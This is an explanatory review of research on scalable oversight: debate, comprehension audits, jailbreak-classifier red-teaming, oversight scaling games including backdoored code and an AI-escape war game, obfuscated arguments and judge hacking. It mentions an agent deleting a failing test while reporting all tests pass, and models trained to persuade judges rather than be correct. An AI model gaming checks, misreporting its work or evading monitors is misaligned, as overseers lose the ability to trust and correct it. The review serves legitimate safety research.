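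Debate and task decomposition don't solve the problem of combining evidence. In the prime-counting debate, the parts had to add up to the total, so an error in the total could be traced to one part. But somebody has to judge how the ten papers depend on one another, and some of the connections may be unknown. An agent could select a few key papers to make this easier, but then people would have to trust its selection.

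In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose shared mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues argue that researchers can't rely on this when judging whether an AI system is safe to release, because the mistake might be discovered only after release. Among other experiments, they propose a larger version of the planted-error test, in which one team hides errors in a collection of papers and another looks for them with AI help.

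### Auditing what the researchers understand

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose checking people's comprehension as well as the papers. They worry that the volume of AI-written work will overwhelm human reviewers before the work becomes too difficult for experts to understand. They cite Anthropic's report that, as of August 2026, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development work, meaning it completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises.

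In a comprehension audit, independent experts choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and study it before telling the researchers responsible. They then meet with the researchers soon enough that nobody has time to cram. The researchers must explain the design, the code and the decisions behind it without using AI to produce their answers. Each important aspect must have at least one researcher who understands it well. The researchers need less detailed knowledge of the results, and they don't have to explain why a model behaves as it does if nobody in the field could.

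If they fail, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until they have closed the gap. A team that fails repeatedly would lose its authority to release anything. Bodkin and colleagues want the meetings to be free of blame and not to affect anyone's performance review.

Auditors would need to examine only a sample. If a share f of the work would fail, the chance that n random audits include at least one failure is

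1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Finding at least one failure with 99% probability takes 17 audits if the failure rate is 25%, and 90 audits if it is 5%. These figures assume that failures are independent, which is doubtful if they cluster in a few overworked teams.

The proposal has not been tested, and it would miss some kinds of error. A researcher can understand an experiment thoroughly and still be wrong about what it shows. The researchers who wrote the ten papers could all pass their audits while relying on the same false assumption, unless an auditor happened to question it.

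## Text and arguments written to deceive

Ten papers that rest on the same false assumption can mislead a reviewer even if nobody intended to deceive. When someone does lie, the reviewer's chance of catching it depends on where the lie is.

Sometimes a dishonest debater argues about an honest text. In the QuALITY debates, one side usually had to defend a wrong answer, but both sides had the same story and neither could change it. Similarly, labelers in OpenAI's critique experiment could compare the misleading summaries with an honest text.

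Sometimes the document itself is false, like a forged invoice or a paper with invented data. Sometimes an AI system hides what it has done. For example, an agent might delete a failing test and report that every test passes. Models trained on human approval have produced wrong programs that got past reviewers, apparently without intent to deceive, but a model that can locate the flaw could hide it more carefully.

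The story experiments cover only the dishonest debater.

### When the document is false

Suppose a debater quotes this line from a science-fiction story: "The captain tested the airlock on Tuesday." The quotation nearly settles whether the captain tested the airlock. The story's text is the only source of facts about the airlock, so once software has found the line there, the main remaining doubt is whether another passage contradicts it.

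Now suppose a factory's maintenance log contains the entry "Relief valve tested on Tuesday, no leaks", and the question is whether anyone tested the valve. The same software would verify the quotation, but the technician may have skipped the test and filled in the log anyway. The value of the entry depends on how often it would appear if nobody had done the test:

odds after reading = odds before × P(entry | tested) / P(entry | not tested)

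Suppose technicians do 90% of the tests and record every test they do. Before anyone opens the log, the odds that someone tested the valve are 9 to 1. If technicians write a false entry after only 1% of skipped tests, the quotation raises the odds to 900 to 1. If they write one after every skipped test, the quotation leaves the odds at 9 to 1. The quotation checker gives the same result in both cases.

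If both debaters have only the forged log, the opponent can't do much to expose it. A false account of a story tends to conflict with some line that the opponent can quote, but a careful forger leaves no such line in the log. The opponent would need evidence from elsewhere, such as pressure readings or the technician's hours. The COVID-19 debates came closest to this, because debaters could cite misinformation sites that the judge couldn't open. However, that study compared debate with consultancy, not honest sources with dishonest ones. No debate experiment appears to have given both sides a falsified document.

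### Accurate facts and manipulative arguments

A debater can also mislead without getting any facts wrong. Liu and colleagues tested this with four detective stories. One model accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect, both told to stick to the story's facts. In the manipulated versions, one side wrote longer arguments, used jargon, relied on logical fallacies or played on the reader's first impression. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate.

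Manipulation moved verdicts an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), so training on such verdicts would reward manipulation by either side. The result doesn't mean that people became less accurate overall, because the team had the honest side use manipulation as often as the dishonest one. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but too few people saw each technique for any single estimate to be statistically significant.

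The experiment may overstate how well these techniques work against a live opponent. The team rewrote one side's speeches but left the other side's unchanged, so the opponent could not point out the new fallacy or explain the jargon.

### A filter for injuries in stories

In an earlier project at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, the attackers wrote the fiction themselves. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that read three sentences of a story and wrote the next one. A second model, the classifier, had to block any sentence that introduced a physical injury to a character. A missed injury stood in for a catastrophe, meaning a failure so serious that it must not happen even once. The team chose injuries because people without special training can recognise them.

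Contractors searched for passages that contained an injury but got past the classifier. The team then trained the classifier on these failures, on automatic paraphrases of them, and on further failures that contractors found using a tool that suggested wording changes.

| Measure | Before this training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
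| Average time to find a failure without it | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injuries missed in ordinary text, out of 2,447 | 2 | 2 |
| Harmless passages blocked | 25.5% | 24.5% |

The 2,447 injuries came from a sample of 100,033 passages, so someone reading at random would have found a missed injury about once in 50,000 passages. Someone searching with the tool needed less than half an hour to find one. Reliability on ordinary text is therefore poor evidence of reliability under attack. The filter did well on ordinary text partly because it was very strict. This strictness did little harm here, because the system could write another sentence when the filter rejected one, and raters found the filtered stories about as good as the unfiltered ones.

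The team later said that its original announcement had been too positive and misleading about what the project had achieved. It had hoped for a classifier with no failures anyone could find. But after publication, one of the researchers took about 40 minutes to write a passage in which a character plainly dies, and the classifier put the chance of an injury at 0.10%. The team suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognise the contractors' style of attack. Most of the contractors' examples were also borderline, so its training data included few blatant injuries of the kind it later missed. The team didn't conclude that such training can't work, since the classifier was small and had been retrained only a few times.

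By 2026 classifiers were much harder to get past. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's defences against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The previous version assessed requests and answers separately, and attackers found ways to make each look harmless on its own. The new version assesses the answer together with the request. A first stage, which uses little compute, screens every exchange by checking the model's internal activity and sends suspicious ones to a second stage that uses more.

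Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the final system. None found a single method that drew out answers to all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. The system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for the earlier version. Experts broke an intermediate version, but needed substantial effort and automated tools to do it.

This standard was easier to meet than Redwood's, where one bad sentence counted as a failure. It was harder in another way, because Redwood's filter could block a quarter of harmless sentences, but a company can't refuse a quarter of harmless requests. Both classifiers looked for content that was present in the text. A reviewer of the maintenance log lacks that advantage, because a false entry can be word for word the same as a true one.

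### Oversight as a contest between unequal players

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how often a weaker model can successfully oversee a stronger one that is working against it. They had language models play four games, including one based on Mafia, a party game in which players try to identify a secret killer.

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success at a gap of 400 points |
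|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer after three rounds of debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | With other villagers, identify the killer among six players | 13.5% |
| Backdoored code | Notice a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| War game | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

The points come from Elo, the chess rating system that Khan and colleagues used for debaters. Each model had a general rating from Chatbot Arena and two ratings in each game, one as overseer and one as opponent. Engels and colleagues assumed that a model's rating in a game stays flat until the model is capable enough to play, then rises in a straight line with its general rating, and levels off when extra ability no longer helps.

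The slopes of these lines show which side benefits more from greater ability. In debate, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters did hardly any better. With backdoors, ability helped the attackers more, but only because stronger models wrote more backdoors that worked, which were no harder to detect than those from weaker models.

The percentages in the table assume that oversight can happen in stages, with a trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every stage must succeed, so with n stages the chance of success is

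p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Suppose a game gives the overseer a 400-point advantage when both players are equally capable. The overseer then has an even chance against a model 400 points stronger. If it instead oversees a model 200 points stronger, and that model oversees the stronger one, each stage succeeds 76% of the time and both succeed 58% of the time. More stages don't always help, because each is another chance to fail. Engels and colleagues calculated the best number of stages for each game from their fitted lines, without running the whole chain.

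Debate has the highest figure largely because of its rules. A judge who guesses at random is right half the time, so oversight that succeeds 51.7% of the time is barely better than chance. In the other games, an overseer who acts at random almost never wins. The figures therefore don't show that a dishonest debater is easier to catch than a model hiding what it has done.

The 51.7% figure comes from TruthfulQA's questions about common falsehoods, not from questions about stories. Similar trends appeared on QuALITY, with the story hidden from the judge, and on logic exercises. On BoolQ's encyclopedia questions, the ratings of both judges and debaters were mostly flat. Each dataset supplied only 20 questions.

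The other games are also rough stand-ins for real deception. The models deceived because they were instructed to, and many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person. In the war game, another model narrated events and decided whether the AI had escaped. Its narration had recurring elements, such as a scientist called Dr Anya Sharma, who appeared in 12% of the transcripts as someone for the AI to manipulate. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the percentages are not a forecast for current systems.

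### Flaws that neither side can find

In the prime-counting debate that Irving and colleagues describe, Alice loses because Bob can work out which half of her count is wrong. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains how a similar debate can fail.

Alice claims that a very large number is prime, but it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters know she is wrong, because a quick test shows that the number isn't prime, though it doesn't reveal the factors. Alice divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false. But finding the factor could take too long to be practical, and a widely used form of encryption relies on this difficulty.

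Bob has to guess which range to challenge, and nine times out of ten he challenges a true claim and loses. If he guesses correctly, Alice splits that range into ten and he must guess again, so his chance of guessing correctly in both rounds is 1 in 100. This is the obfuscated-arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater breaks an easy question into hard ones and the opponent knows there is a flaw but can't locate it. Barnes reported such arguments in debate experiments in 2020, so the problem isn't confined to number theory. A reviewer can have the same problem with a huge program that clearly has a bug somewhere.

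Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose having Bob estimate how likely the claims are to be true instead of asking him to find the flaw. Alice must then choose one claim and say whether his estimate is too high or too low. Bob can say that exactly one of the ten claims is false and that he doesn't know which, which gives each claim a 90% chance of being true and Alice's conclusion no chance.

Suppose Alice picks a claim and says that 90% is too low. To keep the sums short, suppose also that the debate ends there and the judge learns the truth about that claim. Alice gains 0.1 if it is true and loses 0.9 if it is false. She can't locate the false claim either, so on average she gains

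0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

and the obfuscation has earned her nothing. In the full protocol, the debate continues inside the claim she chose, and a person judges only the last and smallest question.

An honest Alice needs two further assumptions to be sure of winning. She must be able to answer every question into which she divides the problem, and her argument must be stable. If each part has at most a small chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a chance

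ρ × ε

of being wrong, where ρ is a modest number, however the errors are related. For example, if two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those studies would have to be wrong to wipe out the majority, so ρ is 4. An argument that needs all ten of its parts to be true has a ρ of 10.

The protocol may reject a correct argument that is too unstable, because it can't distinguish such an argument from an obfuscated one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation because Bob can still defeat false arguments, stable or not. That seems reasonable for a safety check, but it could exclude long proofs and programs in which one small error would invalidate the whole result.

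The theorem requires Bob to use more computation than Alice, and the extra amount grows roughly as 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts in each step. For ten parts, that is about a billion. The proof also treats the person's answer to the last question as the truth. An early version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which undermined the main theorem, and a version dated July 2026 corrects the error.

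### Mistakes that a debater can look for

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* models a person as a source of answers that vary by chance, and requires a protocol to be safe despite both random and systematic errors. Taking the majority of many answers reduces random errors but can make systematic ones worse. If people answer a question correctly 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority of 101 answers is right about 98% of the time. If something about the question misleads people, so that only 40% answer correctly, the majority is right about 2% of the time.

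A debater trained to win has a reason to steer the debate towards questions that judges get wrong. Researchers call this judge hacking. A judge who is right about 99% of questions may still be unsafe, because the debaters influence which questions she answers. Voudouris and others (2026) called for solutions, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* examines replacing the single judge with a jury. Voudouris and others predict that a majority vote will preserve an error that most jurors share. They also argue that a protocol must hold up against the worst claims a debater can reach, not just typical ones.

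The results with model jurors support the concern about shared errors. On panels of three copies of one model, outnumbered jurors with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while those with the wrong answer corrected it only 17.7% of the time. On panels of seven drawn from different models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. Variety among jurors therefore seems to matter more than their number. But this was a mild test, because the debaters argued for fixed claims and didn't search for the jurors' weaknesses.

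Training shows how much damage a search can do. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained models on school mathematics problems using a model's own verdicts, without an answer key. The share of answers that the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at 20%. Even if the judge passed every correct answer, by the end it must have been accepting at least this share of the wrong ones:

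(0.94 − 0.20) / 0.80 ≈ 93%

An opponent can help, as it did in the mathematics training by Kenton and colleagues. But they had to limit the length of the opponent's critiques to stop it from exploiting the judge too.

### Dialogue as an interactive proof

In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) allow for the person's mistakes from the start. An interactive proof is a procedure from computer science in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier, who chooses what to check. Here the prover is a language model and the verifier is a person, with no second AI to argue against the model. The person rejects the model's claim as soon as one check fails and accepts it once enough checks have passed.

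The guarantee depends on knowing how likely a check is to expose a false claim, whatever the model replies. Suppose a false claim would fail at least a quarter of the possible checks, and the person picks checks at random. Ignoring her own mistakes for the moment, the chance that a false claim survives 11 checks is at most

0.75¹¹ ≈ 0.04

But if she wrongly fails a sound check 2% of the time, a true claim survives all 11 with probability

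0.98¹¹ ≈ 0.80

A reviewer who makes 22 checks almost never accepts a false claim, but she also rejects a true claim more than a third of the time. The right number of checks depends on how reliably she can make each one, which depends on her expertise, effort and fatigue.

A dishonest model could try to confine its error to one place. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an organiser who checks a conference schedule for conflicts. If there is one conflict among 1,000 requirements, each random check has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it. She would need almost 3,000 random checks for a 95% chance of finding it, so checking all 1,000 requirements would be quicker.

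Some mathematical tasks have checks that avoid this problem. To check a claimed product of two large tables of numbers (matrices), a person can multiply both sides by the same random column of zeros and ones and compare the results. A single wrong entry makes the results differ at least half the time, wherever the model puts it, so a false product passes five such checks at most 1 time in 32. Nobody has an equivalent check for a contract or a maintenance log. Even the check on the schedule works only if nobody has falsified the records of rooms and speakers.

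There is little evidence yet of how well people would perform as verifiers. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could identify some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. In the team's own simulations, a second language model acted as the verifier on difficult science and general questions, and it rejected most of the wrong answers that the first model was told to defend. In ordinary use, the answers it accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for only some pairs of models.
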